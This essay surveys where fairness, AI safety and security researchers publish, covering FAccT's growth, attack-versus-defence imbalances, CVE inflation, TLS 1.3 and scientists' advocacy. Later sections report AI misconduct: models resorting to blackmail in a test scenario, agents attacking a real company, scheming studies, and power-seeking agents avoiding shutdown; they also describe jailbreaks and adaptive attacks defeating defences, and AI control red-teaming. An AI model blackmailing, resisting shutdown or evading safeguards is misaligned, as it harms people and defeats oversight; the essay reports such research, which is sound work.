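Fairness researchers started inside the main discipline. Their first workshop, in 2014, was part of NeurIPS, and its organizers wrote the announcement for machine-learning researchers. They cited a White House report on big data that warned of discrimination by automated decisions. The workshop's abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, lists technical questions: how to classify people accurately without discriminatory bias, which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful, and how to test whether a classifier complies with a policy. The organizers presented these partly as problems that might have "novel computational solutions".

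This framing made sense for that audience, and participants were also to discuss the legal and moral issues. But workshop organizers usually have to apply again each year, and a workshop paper generally counts for much less than one in the main programme.

After four years of workshops, the organizers held their own conference at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, under the name FAT*, for fairness, accountability and transparency. According to the press release from ACM FAccT, they expected more than 450 people, although the programme had only 17 peer-reviewed papers. The subject had evidently attracted an audience before it had produced much research. The programme committee gave two prizes for best paper, one to a mathematical study of the cost of fairness and the other to a study of risk scores in a child-protection service that combined statistics with an account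 of how the service worked.

FAccT's first proceedings appeared in a series for machine-learning research. In 2019 the conference became affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, which has published the proceedings since. The affiliation helped FAccT as the IEEE's had helped the security symposium, because a department that knew nothing about algorithmic fairness would still recognize an ACM conference.

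The organizers then tried to make it less of a computer science conference. For the 2020 meeting in Barcelona they added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, so that papers in those fields would not have to compete with technical ones. They also added sessions for criticizing the field itself, including one about when people should refuse to design, build or deploy a system. In *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, Shin (2020), who had attended every year, welcomed the change but thought that eight-minute talks full of equations were a poor way to reach people from other disciplines. Immediately after that meeting the conference took its present name, FAccT. The research questions in its official description now include whether anyone should hand certain decisions to computers at all, which was not among the 2014 questions.

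FAccT has kept growing. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports 985 submissions, up from 812 the year before, and 325 accepted papers (33 percent). After rejecting 52 papers for breaking the submission rules, the organizers needed nearly 2,800 reviews and had 640 reviewers. They wrote that the pool had not grown as fast as the submissions and that some reviewers had stopped responding. Having qualified reviewers was a main reason for a separate conference, and the conference's growth has made them scarce.

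FAccT's organizers also let authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings. Scholars in some disciplines need this option because their departments reward journal articles and may give no credit for a conference paper. For a sociologist, FAccT is mainly a place to meet people and get comments, while for a computer scientist it can also help in getting a job. This may partly explain why adding tracks for other disciplines did not by itself change who wrote most of the papers.

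### Three studies of what FAccT publishes

Three groups of researchers have counted what the conference published in its early years, and all three presented their results at FAccT. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) covers the 224 papers and abstracts from 2018 to 2021. Its co-authors included Jon Kleinberg, who had helped prove that definitions of fairness conflict. It classifies 69 percent of the papers as being about fairness, 26 percent about transparency and 26 percent about accountability, with some papers in several categories. Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, and few with fair procedures. Work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools and industry standards and contained little about regulation.

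About 61 percent of the papers came from science and engineering, 30 percent from the humanities, social sciences and arts, and 10 percent from law. The share of legal and social research rose over the four years. Downloadable data strongly influenced the technical work. Of the 75 papers that used an existing data set, 14 used American census records on income and 13 used ProPublica's Florida records. Only 23 of the 224 papers collected original data.

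Laufer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 918 people who had written, reviewed or organized for FAccT, but only 60 replied. On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents gave the conference 3.95 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines and 3.11 when asked how the mixture of disciplines had affected the quality of peer review. None described themselves as conservative or libertarian. With so few replies, the survey is more useful as a list of complaints than as a measure of opinion. The researchers also said they had started out believing that the conference needed more varied topics and politics.

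Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, asked whether papers dealt with actual harm to actual people. They read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of 526 papers from 2018 to 2021, some from FAccT and some from AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society that also started in 2018. They called a paper concrete if it dealt with an existing technology or a specific group of people, and 52 percent of the papers qualified. They also counted papers that didn't mention any effect of algorithms on individuals or groups:

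| Papers that mention no such effect | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES | 70% | 61% | 39% | 34% |
| FAccT | 12% | 32% | 28% | 22% |

The FAccT figure for 2018 comes from only two papers, so the apparent worsening the next year may mean little. The fall at AIES is much clearer. Over the same period, the share of papers at both conferences that seriously addressed unequal effects rose from 12 to 37 percent. Birhane and colleagues still called the field's treatment of marginalized groups shallow. They found that many papers using ProPublica's data tried to make reoffending predictions fairer without asking why the police arrest some people more than others, or whether better predictions would help defendants.

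Two people read most of the papers and agreed closely on the labels, so the counts are probably reliable. How to interpret them is more debatable. The scheme classified mainly mathematical treatments of fairness as abstract, but Chouldechova's formula, which is abstract in this sense, explained a dispute about real defendants. A low score is a stronger criticism of a conference where nobody follows up the mathematics than of any one mathematical paper.

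*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined where the people in the data used in FAccT papers came from. Its analysis covered 128 of 416 papers published between 2018 and 2022, because the others had no human participants or did not make clear which country the participants came from. In 84 percent of the 128, every participant was from a Western country, and in 63 percent every participant was American. An earlier study found that 73 percent of papers at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, used Western samples.

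Part of the American share comes from reuse of the census and Florida records, since each paper that used them counted the same Americans again. Only researchers who did their own interviews and surveys brought in people from a wider range of countries, and that work takes longer and costs more. A doctoral student can download the Florida data in a minute, but may need a year and a grant to study a welfare system in India, where caste could matter more than the categories in American data.

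The 2026 programme suggests that the conference has moved on from its early focus on definitions of fairness. Of the 325 accepted papers, 115 were mainly about evaluation, 78 about people's experiences with AI systems, and 40 about power and practice. Only 32 were mainly about developing and deploying systems, and 30 about law and policy. These categories differ from those of Laufer and colleagues, so they can't be used to calculate a trend, but law's share doesn't seem to have grown much since 2021.

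### Fairness papers in the main conferences

Fairness research also stayed in the main conferences, which probably publish most of its papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to count papers on responsible AI at FAccT, AIES and four general conferences. The number of papers on fairness and bias rose from 212 in 2023 to 462 in 2025. Responsible AI as a whole made up 67 percent of the papers at FAccT and about 8 percent at each of the general conferences.

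But NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025, so 8 percent comes to over 400, which is more than FAccT's entire programme for 2026. The method is rough. It missed about a third of FAccT's papers, though presumably nearly all of them are about responsible AI, and it may have counted some papers at the general conferences that use "bias" in its statistical sense.

The 8 percent share has hardly changed since 2019. This could be seen as a success, since research on responsible AI has kept pace with the enormous growth of the general conferences. But the subject has not taken a larger part of the discipline's attention, despite FAccT's growth and a great deal of publicity about biased systems. The separate conference didn't draw fairness research away from the main ones, but I see no sign that it gave the subject more weight there.

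Research on equity in technology also appears at other disciplines' conferences. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) found 202 papers on equity published up to 2022. Of these, 61 were in fairness conferences, including 40 at FAccT, and 141 were in conferences on human-computer interaction, which had been running much longer. Researchers who study how poor or disabled people use technology often already had somewhere to publish and did not need a new conference.

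### Where AI safety researchers publish

AI safety researchers took longer to build formal venues, partly because many of them needed such venues less. Much of the field worked for companies and charities, which can hire someone on the strength of a preprint or a blog post. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 as an offshoot of the discussion site LessWrong, let approved members publish the day they finished writing. Readers voted on posts and debated them in the comments.

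Forum posts suited speculative work that had no standard method, and readers could see criticism beside the original. But nobody had to check a proof or rerun an experiment. A post by an unknown author might not be read seriously, and votes may reflect agreement as much as quality. University committees could hardly count the posts as publications.

Alexander Turner's work appeared both on the forum and at a main conference. In 2019, as a doctoral student, he posted an argument that most goals would lead a capable agent to keep its options open, for instance by avoiding being switched off. He and his colleagues turned this into theorems, which NeurIPS published in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The reviewers could judge whether the theorems followed from the assumptions, but it was harder to say whether trained AI systems resemble the perfectly optimal agents in the theorems.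 Acceptance at NeurIPS made the worry more respectable, though Turner himself later warned people against reading too much into the result.

A main conference can also spread a method to many people who don't share the worry behind it. In 2017 NeurIPS published a paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues on training systems from human preferences. People compared pairs of short video clips, and the system learned from about 900 comparisons to make a simulated robot do a backflip. Christiano wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. Companies later used the method to train chatbots, which gave safety researchers more influence on the field than any forum post had. Machine-learning researchers could adopt the method because it made products work better, whether or not they worried about losing control of AI.

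Stanford HAI counted 276 papers on security and safety at the six conferences in 2023 and 641 in 2025, making it the largest of the four topics. This category is also a mixture, covering protection against misuse and cyberattack as well as accidents. The growth is good evidence that safety has become a normal subject for peer review, but the count does not show how many of these papers concern the field's founding worry.

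Safety researchers have also run workshops at the main conferences, including a series that began in 2019 at AAAI, a large general AI conference, and a workshop at NeurIPS in 2022. These let them meet machine-learning researchers with little effort, but they had the same weaknesses as the early fairness workshops.

AAAI has since offered a special track, which falls between a workshop and a separate conference. It ran one on safe and robust AI in 2023 and broadened the name to include responsible AI in 2024. In 2025 it introduced a track on AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A track can have its own reviewers and criteria, and its papers still appear in the proceedings of a conference that is well known in computer science departments. For a young researcher who wants a university job, this may be the best option available. The drawback is that the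 larger conference decides each year whether the track exists and what it covers, as the changing names show.

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, or SaTML, first met in 2023. The IEEE's name gave it credibility, as it had for the security symposium. SaTML also brought security researchers' habits to machine learning, including the requirement that authors state what an attacker knows and can do. This requirement suits research on how an outsider might corrupt a model's training data, but it is harder to apply when there is no attacker and the danger comes from the goals a system has learned.

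The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI. Its founders put safety and ethics under one name, although the two communities have often kept apart. Like the first FAT* meeting, the conference brings researchers together with policymakers, who would be unlikely to attend a session at NeurIPS. But a hiring committee has little reason to recognize a new association, and FAccT's experience suggests that an established society's name would help.

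Journals have been harder to sustain. Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", helped to start *Distill* in 2017 to publish clear, interactive articles on machine learning, many of them about what happens inside neural networks. Its volunteer editors suspended it in 2021, citing burnout. Olah's group at Anthropic now publishes similar long articles on its own website, where it controls the format and timing and has no trouble finding readers. It invites outside researchers to comment on some of the articles, but no independent editor can reject one.

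## Attack papers in computer security and the gap to practice

Computer security researchers run their own conferences, so they can decide what counts as a good result. Their reviewers have long welcomed attack papers, which mainly show that someone can break a system. The field also needs defence papers, which offer ways to prevent, detect or withstand attacks, but these are usually harder to publish. This affects which problems researchers choose and how closely their work resembles what criminals and spies do.

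### Why an attack is easier to publish

Let S be a system, and let A be the set of every attack that anyone might try on it, now or later. The two kinds of paper make different claims:

- **Attack paper:** some attack in A breaks S.
- **Defence paper:** no attack in A breaks S.

One working attack shows that a system can be broken, but no number of failed attacks can show that it is secure, because the possible attacks include ones nobody has thought of yet. Anderson's panel made much the same point in 1972 about failed break-ins. *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015) compares security to physics, where experiments can refute a theory but never prove it, and concludes that every security claim has a lifetime.

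That lifetime may be short even for a good defence. If 20 later teams each have an independent 10 percent chance of breaking it, the chance that it survives them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

Authors can make a defence easier to establish by stating a threat model that shrinks A, such as one where the attacker cannot see inside the system. Bell and LaPadula could prove a theorem because they considered only certain ways of leaking information. But a smaller A makes the result less useful, and reviewers may object that a real attacker would not respect the limits.

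Reviewers have reason to be wary of defences. After researchers found that changes a person would hardly notice in an image could make a classifier fail, many groups proposed ways to prevent it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports tests of nine such defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, seven of which failed. Those seven had mostly hidden the information that standard attacks relied on, which stopped those attacks but left the classifiers little more robust than before.

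### Counting attacks and defences

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, tried to measure the imbalance between attack and defence research in AI security. Zhang took 16 systematization papers, which are long reviews that organize existing work on a subject, and hand-labelled each cited work as attack, defence or other. Without duplicates, the reviews cited 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

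The imbalance was larger in security venues, with 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers (2.10 to 1), than in AI venues (1.12 to 1). All four leading security conferences had more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios between 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS and 3.50 to 1 at USENIX Security, while NeurIPS and three other general AI conferences had slightly more defences than attacks. Computer-vision conferences were an exception among the AI venues, and one had 17 attack papers for each defence paper.

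Zhang thinks reviewers judge attacks and defences by different standards. An attack can succeed against one version of one model in favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and data sets, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slower or less accurate. Defences can also be more expensive. A university laboratory can use ordinary equipment to extract a neural network from a chip by measuring the chip's physical emissions, but preventing this may require a new chip. Companies also have little reason to publish their defences, so some may be missing from the literature.

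The size of the imbalance depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. With duplicates left in, the 16 reviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40. One review, about attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, accounts for 172 of those attacks and only 5 of the defences. Without it, the ratio is 1.10. Removing a review of certified robustness, a type of defence with a mathematical guarantee, instead raises the ratio to 1.92. The direction of the imbalance is more certain, since 11 of the 16 reviews cite more attacks than defences. But review authors choose what to cite, and Zhang does not report checking whether a second person would have assigned the same labels.

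Zhang also counted papers in 21 other surveys and reports an average ratio of 2.15 attack papers to each defence paper for the 15 where a ratio could be calculated. Averaging ratios exaggerates an imbalance. Two surveys of equal size, one with four attacks per defence and the other with four defences per attack, would average 2.125 even though their combined counts are balanced. The surveys' average counts, about 42 attack papers and 29 defence papers, give a ratio of roughly 1.4.

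One objection to Zhang's conclusion that the field should reward defence more is that researchers have to find out how systems fail before they can protect them, so a young field ought to produce many attacks. Zhang replies that the gap opened around 2016 and widened as the field grew, and that subjects such as altered images are already well studied. That is a fair reply for the older subjects, but it doesn't settle whether the gap is closing now. Zhang attributes the apparent narrowing after 2022 to the time reviews take to catch up with new papers, so the sample is a poor guide to the last few years.

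The other objection is that good defences already exist, but companies do not adopt them because they are expensive or slow systems down. If so, engineering work would help more than further defence papers. Zhang partly accepts this and asks for support for deployment and maintenance as well, but adds that researchers cannot build on defences that companies keep private.

A much larger count suggests the opposite. In *Who Shares What?*, Walter, Sauerwein and Woods (2026) used a language model to label 9,728 abstracts from four academic and six industry conferences, held between 2014 and 2022, as offensive, defensive or neutral. All four academic conferences, the same ones that Zhang found to favour attacks, had accepted more defensive than offensive work. Of the ten conferences, only DEF CON, a hacker conference, had more offensive than defensive talks.

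The two results can both be right, because Walter and colleagues covered all of computer security and Zhang only the part concerned with AI. The labels may also differ, since the abstract of an attack paper often ends with suggested repairs, and a tool that finds flaws could count as attack or defence. The language model agreed with human labellers on 92.4 percent of a sample of 264 abstracts, but both judged only abstracts. The claim that most research is on attacks has some support for AI security, but it would be wrong to make it about security research as a whole.

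### Vulnerability numbers as proof of impact

A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number is also a convenient way for researchers to show that their attack papers matter. The CVE programme gives each reported software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The number is only an identifier, and when a software maker does not assign its own numbers, an outside body can assign one with little or no checking.

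Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues (2025), in *Confusing Value with Enumeration*, found that the share of papers at the four leading security conferences that mentioned a CVE number rose from 10.7 percent in 2010–2014 to 18.7 percent in 2020–2024. They then traced all 1,803 CVE numbers for vulnerabilities that 304 papers from the later period claimed to have discovered. At least two experts judged each case.

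| What happened to the report | Numbers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers fixed the flaw | 1,135 | 63% |
| Maintainers confirmed it but had not fixed it | 54 | 3% |
| The record was still withheld | 274 | 15% |
| The software appeared abandoned | 101 | 5.6% |
| Public information did not show the outcome | 161 | 8.9% |
| Maintainers ignored the report | 26 | 1.4% |
| Maintainers disputed it | 52 | 2.9% |

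The last five rows make up the 34 percent that maintainers had not publicly confirmed or had disputed. Nearly half of that share consists of withheld records, many of them recent, so the figure is less bad than it sounds. Maintainers disputed few of the numbers, and four papers account for 20 of the 52 disputes. One of those papers claimed 61 numbers, 32 of them for products that their makers had stopped supporting years earlier.

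Schloegel and colleagues also surveyed 103 people in the field, most of them experienced reviewers. More than half wrongly believed that someone always verifies a flaw before it gets a CVE number. Sixty-eight percent said CVE numbers improved their impression of a paper, yet 67 percent said they should not affect whether a paper is accepted. Over a third of the authors surveyed recalled reviewers asking for CVE numbers.

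Before explaining the subject of the survey, Schloegel and colleagues showed each person part of an invented abstract. Half read that a new technique had found "several CVEs", and the others read "several vulnerabilities". The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the work's real-world impact, so the survey gave no evidence of an implicit bias toward CVEs. With only about 50 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest bias. Public summaries of reviews at one 2024 conference suggest that reviewers sometimes openly count CVEs in a paper's favor. The summaries listed CVEs among the reasons for acceptance for 5 of the 19 accepted papers that claimed them.

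The incentive mostly affects research that looks for bugs. Papers on fuzzing, which means feeding a program a huge volume of unusual inputs to make it fail, claimed 38 percent of the numbers. A researcher who needs a high count can run a fuzzing tool on many small, neglected programs. That may well produce real fixes, but it gives the researcher less reason to ask which flaws an attacker would bother to use.

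### Attackers in papers and attackers in practice

Which attacks criminals use has been an awkward question for research on AI security. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) brought together academics and people from Meta and security companies. The title refers to a common way of fooling a model with calculations based on its internal numbers. Attackers outside the laboratory mostly guess, or target another part of the system.

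The group read every paper on attacking or protecting machine learning from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Apruzzese said in a later talk that there were 88 such papers out of 1,549. Of the 88, 89 percent tested only neural networks, 63 percent dealt with images, and 80 percent used standard research data sets.

An attack paper might describe a single model that immediately accepts or rejects a post, but Facebook's spam filter passed posts through several layers, some of which did not use machine learning. The first layers stopped large-scale attacks, such as thousands of test messages. A spammer had to get past every layer, and the response could be delayed, so it was hard to learn which layer had caught the message.

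Cost also explains some of the difference. The head of AI at the security company Sophos said that the expensive part for a criminal was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious mark, rather than fooling the model. He asked why his company should prioritize altered inputs when simpler methods already got past its detectors. In 2020 the consulting firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 percent of cyberattacks would use corrupted training data, stolen models or altered inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues found that practitioners still treated such threats as a low priority in 2022.

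For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who built AI systems what outsiders could see or change, and compared the answers with what six well-known kinds of attack require. Each kind was possible against some of the systems, but research on these attacks assumed too much access. An attack that requires full knowledge of the model and the ability to submit inputs would have been possible against 4.1 percent of the systems. An attack that requires only the ability to submit inputs would have been possible against 34.6 percent.

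Corrupting the training data is another example. Most papers on this attack assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 percent of the data, but companies in the survey usually took either very little or a great deal of their data from public sources.

Most papers on stealing a model needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, a range that only about 12 percent of respondents allowed. These figures partly overstate the mismatch, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works on systems with a higher limit or none, which Grosse and colleagues put at 28.8 percent of the total. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own companies, so it measures opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks.

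Later work gives some support to the sceptics. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks with published success rates above 95 percent did much worse against commercial cloud services, partly because of mistakes in how researchers had tested them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that intruders use gradient calculations. However, that citation adds no new evidence, and criminals have little reason to publish their methods.

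Academics rarely meet the practitioners who might correct these assumptions. Walter and colleagues found that only 5 percent of academic authors had also spoken at an industry or insurance conference. Academic abstracts said little about maintaining systems or recovering after an attack. Insurers' conferences spent much more time on how companies respond to a break-in.

### Whether security research is a science

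In 2008 Brad Martin of the NSA started a research network to make security more scientific. According to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), he was supposedly responding to a member of the agency's science board, who asked why communications security rested on a science while in cybersecurity "we are competing who will hire more hackers". The network's leaders answered that the security models they had studied in the 1980s, which were similar to Bell–LaPadula, were already science. By then it was clear that such models had trouble with commercial customers.

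Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research and Paul van Oorschot of Carleton University reviewed many such calls for a science of security in 2017. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) summarizes their main argument. A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, while a science draws conclusions from observing the world. Researchers go wrong when they treat a proved guarantee as a property of an actual machine, because the machine may not satisfy the assumptions. Herley and van Oorschot also thought that experimental work on security too often set out to confirm existing beliefs instead of looking for evidence against them.

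Herley pointed out a related difficulty in 2016. No observation can refute the claim that a precaution is necessary. If an expert says people must change their passwords every month to be safe, and somebody ignores the rule without harm, the expert can say that this person was lucky or that the break-in has not come yet. As a result, lists of precautions tend to grow and rarely shrink.

On this view, attack papers make up much of the field's scientific work because they refute security claims. *Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* recommends that designers use newly discovered flaws to strengthen systems step by step. But a refutation's value depends on whether anyone relied on the claim. For example, an attack that needs control of 30 percent of a company's training data refutes a safety claim that the company may never have made.

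### Cryptographers and mass surveillance

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, made a broader criticism in his essay *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015). He asked why academic cryptographers had done so little to prevent the mass collection of ordinary people's communications by the NSA and its partners, which Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013.

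He traced part of the answer to two papers from the early 1980s. David Chaum described a way to hide who was messaging whom. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali precisely defined what it means for encryption to reveal nothing about a message. Academic cryptography took Goldwasser and Micali's work as its model, while a separate community did most of the research on Chaum's problem. The definition led to decades of excellent mathematics, but encrypting the contents of a message does not hide that two people are in contact, which is often what a government wants to know.

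Rogaway also complained that cryptographers had come to treat the adversary as an abstraction, even a cartoon devil on a slide. Snowden's documents described agencies that, like Facebook's spammers, chose an easier route than the one in the papers. They often avoided strong encryption instead of breaking it, for example by tapping the private links between companies' data centres, where data travelled unencrypted.

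Rogaway urged his colleagues to think hard before taking military money and to work on protecting people from surveillance. His criticism does not apply to everyone, since members of the cryptographers' international association had passed a resolution condemning mass surveillance in 2014, and researchers on anonymous communication had been working on the problem all along. He was criticizing what the larger field rewarded. A graduate student could build a career on elegant constructions that nobody would use, and the main conferences gave little extra credit for solving an urgent problem with ordinary mathematics.

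### Repairs, disclosure and TLS 1.3

Attack research also has a good practical justification because it helps get flaws fixed. The leading security conferences require authors to tell a product's makers about a flaw before publishing it. Schloegel and colleagues found that some researchers had evidently ignored this rule, but that maintainers had fixed 63 percent of the flaws they traced. Without the papers, many of these flaws would presumably have remained until someone malicious found them.

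Attacks can also improve a design before anyone uses it, as they did with TLS 1.3, a version of the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. For years, TLS had followed a cycle that the cryptographers Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe described in 2016 as design, release, break and patch. Academics repeatedly published attacks on versions already in use, and engineers rushed to fix them.

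The Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body that writes the standard, invited academics to examine its drafts of TLS 1.3. Some proved that the proposed protocol had certain properties, and others used software to search for sequences of messages that would break it. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues reported that one proposed feature would have let an attacker impersonate a user in certain circumstances. The engineers protected users by changing the design before it was final, and the researchers still published the attack at a leading conference, which helped their careers.

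The new version also partly answered Rogaway. In 2014 the task force had declared mass monitoring a form of attack that its protocols should resist where possible. Older versions of TLS allowed a key-exchange method that let anyone who recorded traffic and later obtained the website's long-term key read it. TLS 1.3 removed that method. Some banks objected because they used it to inspect traffic on their own networks, but the task force did not restore it.

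The academics' proofs did not solve every practical problem. Some network equipment blocked connections that looked unfamiliar, so the designers had to make TLS 1.3 resemble the previous version before they published it in August 2018. The next year Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on an optional mode that uses a key shared in advance. The earlier proofs were sound, but they assumed that each party would act only as a client or only as a server, and real machines could break that assumption, as Herley and van Oorschot would have expected.

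Few other parts of security have such good conditions. There was one public standard, its editors wanted criticism before publication, and a small number of browser makers could adopt it quickly. Makers of cheap home routers have no comparable process, and few researchers build careers on fixing routers.

### Jailbreaks and model failures

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Chatbots accept messages from anyone, so a researcher can usually attack one with only an ordinary customer's access. The objection that papers assume attackers have too much access is therefore weaker for chatbots than it was for spam filters.

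Zhang's figures give a rough idea of whether the preference for attacks has carried over to AI safety. Four surveys of attacks on large language models cite a total of 156 attack papers and 86 defence papers, about 1.8 to 1, although some papers probably appear in more than one survey. Of the most recent surveys, one cites 41 attacks and 8 defences, and another cites 25 attacks and 31 defences. A review of systems for blocking jailbreaks cites more defences than attacks, as one would expect from its subject. Zhang warns that the sample may not represent research on safety and alignment, so these numbers describe the part of AI safety closest to computer security.

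The difficulty of defending has carried over more clearly. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the group adapted its attacks to each defence, it got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. Researchers had published much the same result about image classifiers in 2018, but many in machine learning were still testing new defences only against old attacks.

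Developers have reasons for building defences that university researchers don't share. In early 2025 Anthropic published a system that screens its models' inputs and outputs. An early version withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a jailbreak that worked on every forbidden question, but it refused too many harmless requests. A revised version refused few harmless requests but needed about 24 percent more computing, and a few participants in a public test got through every stage. A university group could hardly have run this system on a commercial chatbot or recruited so many people to attack it.

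Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found general jailbreaks for every system it tested. For one kind of dangerous request, however, the expert time needed had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Both models failed by the usual standard of a defence paper, but the later one was much better protected by the economic standard that Apruzzese and colleagues recommend, because attacking it took far more expert time.

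Papers on model failures differ because the danger comes from the system itself, not from an outsider. A team can publish a paper by showing that a model deceived its overseers in one test. A team that claims to have trained deception out of a model must show that it will not return in new situations, or in a model that can tell when it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in an invented office scenario, but that it had not seen this in real use. That year Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI systems to early attempts to teach apes language. They thought both relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions.

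That criticism is similar to the one practitioners made of altered images, and it was reasonable for invented scenarios. The Hugging Face breach weakened it for one type of failure, since the agents there attacked a real company. Each of the other failures in the literature still needs its own evidence that it would occur outside a test.

Some AI safety researchers have borrowed the security field's habits to study defences. In work on AI control, one group designs safeguards on the assumption that a model is trying to get round them, and another group tries to defeat the safeguards on the model's behalf. This is close to Bernard Peters's advice to treat programs as hostile. It also gives a defence paper a definite result, namely how much harm the second group could do for a given loss of safe work.

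Flaw reporting is less organized in AI than in ordinary software. Papers on attacking machine-learning models contain about 0.05 CVE numbers each, compared with 7.6 for papers on fuzzing. With so few CVEs, researchers have less temptation to inflate the count, but it is also hard to find out what happened after a paper came out. In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a way for developers to share reports, because a flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models.

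## Scientists who campaign and scientists who stay neutral

A flaw report or a conference paper helps only if a company or a government acts on it. Researchers who think the people in charge are ignoring a danger can publish their evidence and leave the rest to others, or they can campaign. Campaigning may get the danger dealt with, but the researchers, or their whole field, may lose the reputation for impartiality that made officials listen to them. Climate scientists have argued about this since the 1980s, and psychologists and communication researchers have tested some of their claims.

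### Schneider's bind and Pielke's four roles

In a 1989 magazine interview, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that as a scientist he had to tell the whole truth, with all the doubts and caveats. But as a human being he also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which took public support and therefore a lot of media coverage. So, he said, scientists had to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. He thought no formula could solve this "double ethical bind". Each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped "that means being both".

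Critics usually left out that last remark. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon wrote in the American Physical Society's newsletter that Schneider had told scientists to "consider stretching the truth", words that Schneider had not used. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about interviews too short for either the caveats or the risks. He suggested using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short statements with articles and books that gave the details. He also wanted scientists to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while what to do is a choice of values. This is sensible advice, but it relies on people looking up the longer version. By Schneider's account, Simon kept using the shortened quotation for months after hearing the context.

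James Hansen went much further than Schneider. After his 1988 Senate testimony, he mostly kept out of public debate for about 15 years. In 2006 he accused NASA's press office of trying to control what he said, and the agency's inspector general later concluded that the office had played down climate research. Police arrested Hansen in 2009 at a protest against coal mining in West Virginia, and again in 2011 at a protest outside the White House against an oil pipeline. He retired from NASA in 2013 so that he could campaign and support lawsuits against the government.

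The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. tried to sort out the choices in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He described four roles for a scientist, using the example of a visitor who wants somewhere to eat:

- A **pure scientist** publishes findings without regard to how anyone uses them, like someone who hands the visitor a textbook on nutrition.
- A **science arbiter** answers the factual questions that officials ask, as a hotel concierge might say how far away a restaurant is.
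- An **issue advocate** argues for one policy, or one restaurant.
- An **honest broker** sets out all the options and what each would involve, and lets the visitor choose.

Pielke considered all four legitimate and thought the right one depended on how much people agreed about values and how certain the facts were. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive, so a meteorologist who says where it is heading has nearly settled what to do. Biology could not settle a dispute about abortion in the same way. In such disputes, Pielke objected to what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which scientists push a policy while claiming only to report the facts. On this view, Hansen was more honest in getting arrested for protesting than a scientist who writes a supposedly neutral report to support a carbon tax.

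Climate change has features of both examples. Most people want to avoid severe droughts, but they disagree about who should pay to prevent them. An honest broker would have to set out the options on energy, taxes and farming, and few scientists know enough to do that alone. Pielke thought the role suited expert groups better than individuals.

### The case for neutrality and the case for advocacy

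In 2024 Ulf Büntgen, a geographer at Cambridge, argued in a climate journal that researchers should have no vested interest in the outcome of their studies. He also worried that activists who "pretend to be scientists" might damage the credibility of the whole field, the student newspaper Varsity reported. Others who favour neutrality argue that because the public sees scientists as impartial, they get a hearing that most people trying to influence climate policy do not. A scientist who joins a campaign in one dispute may lose that advantage in the next.

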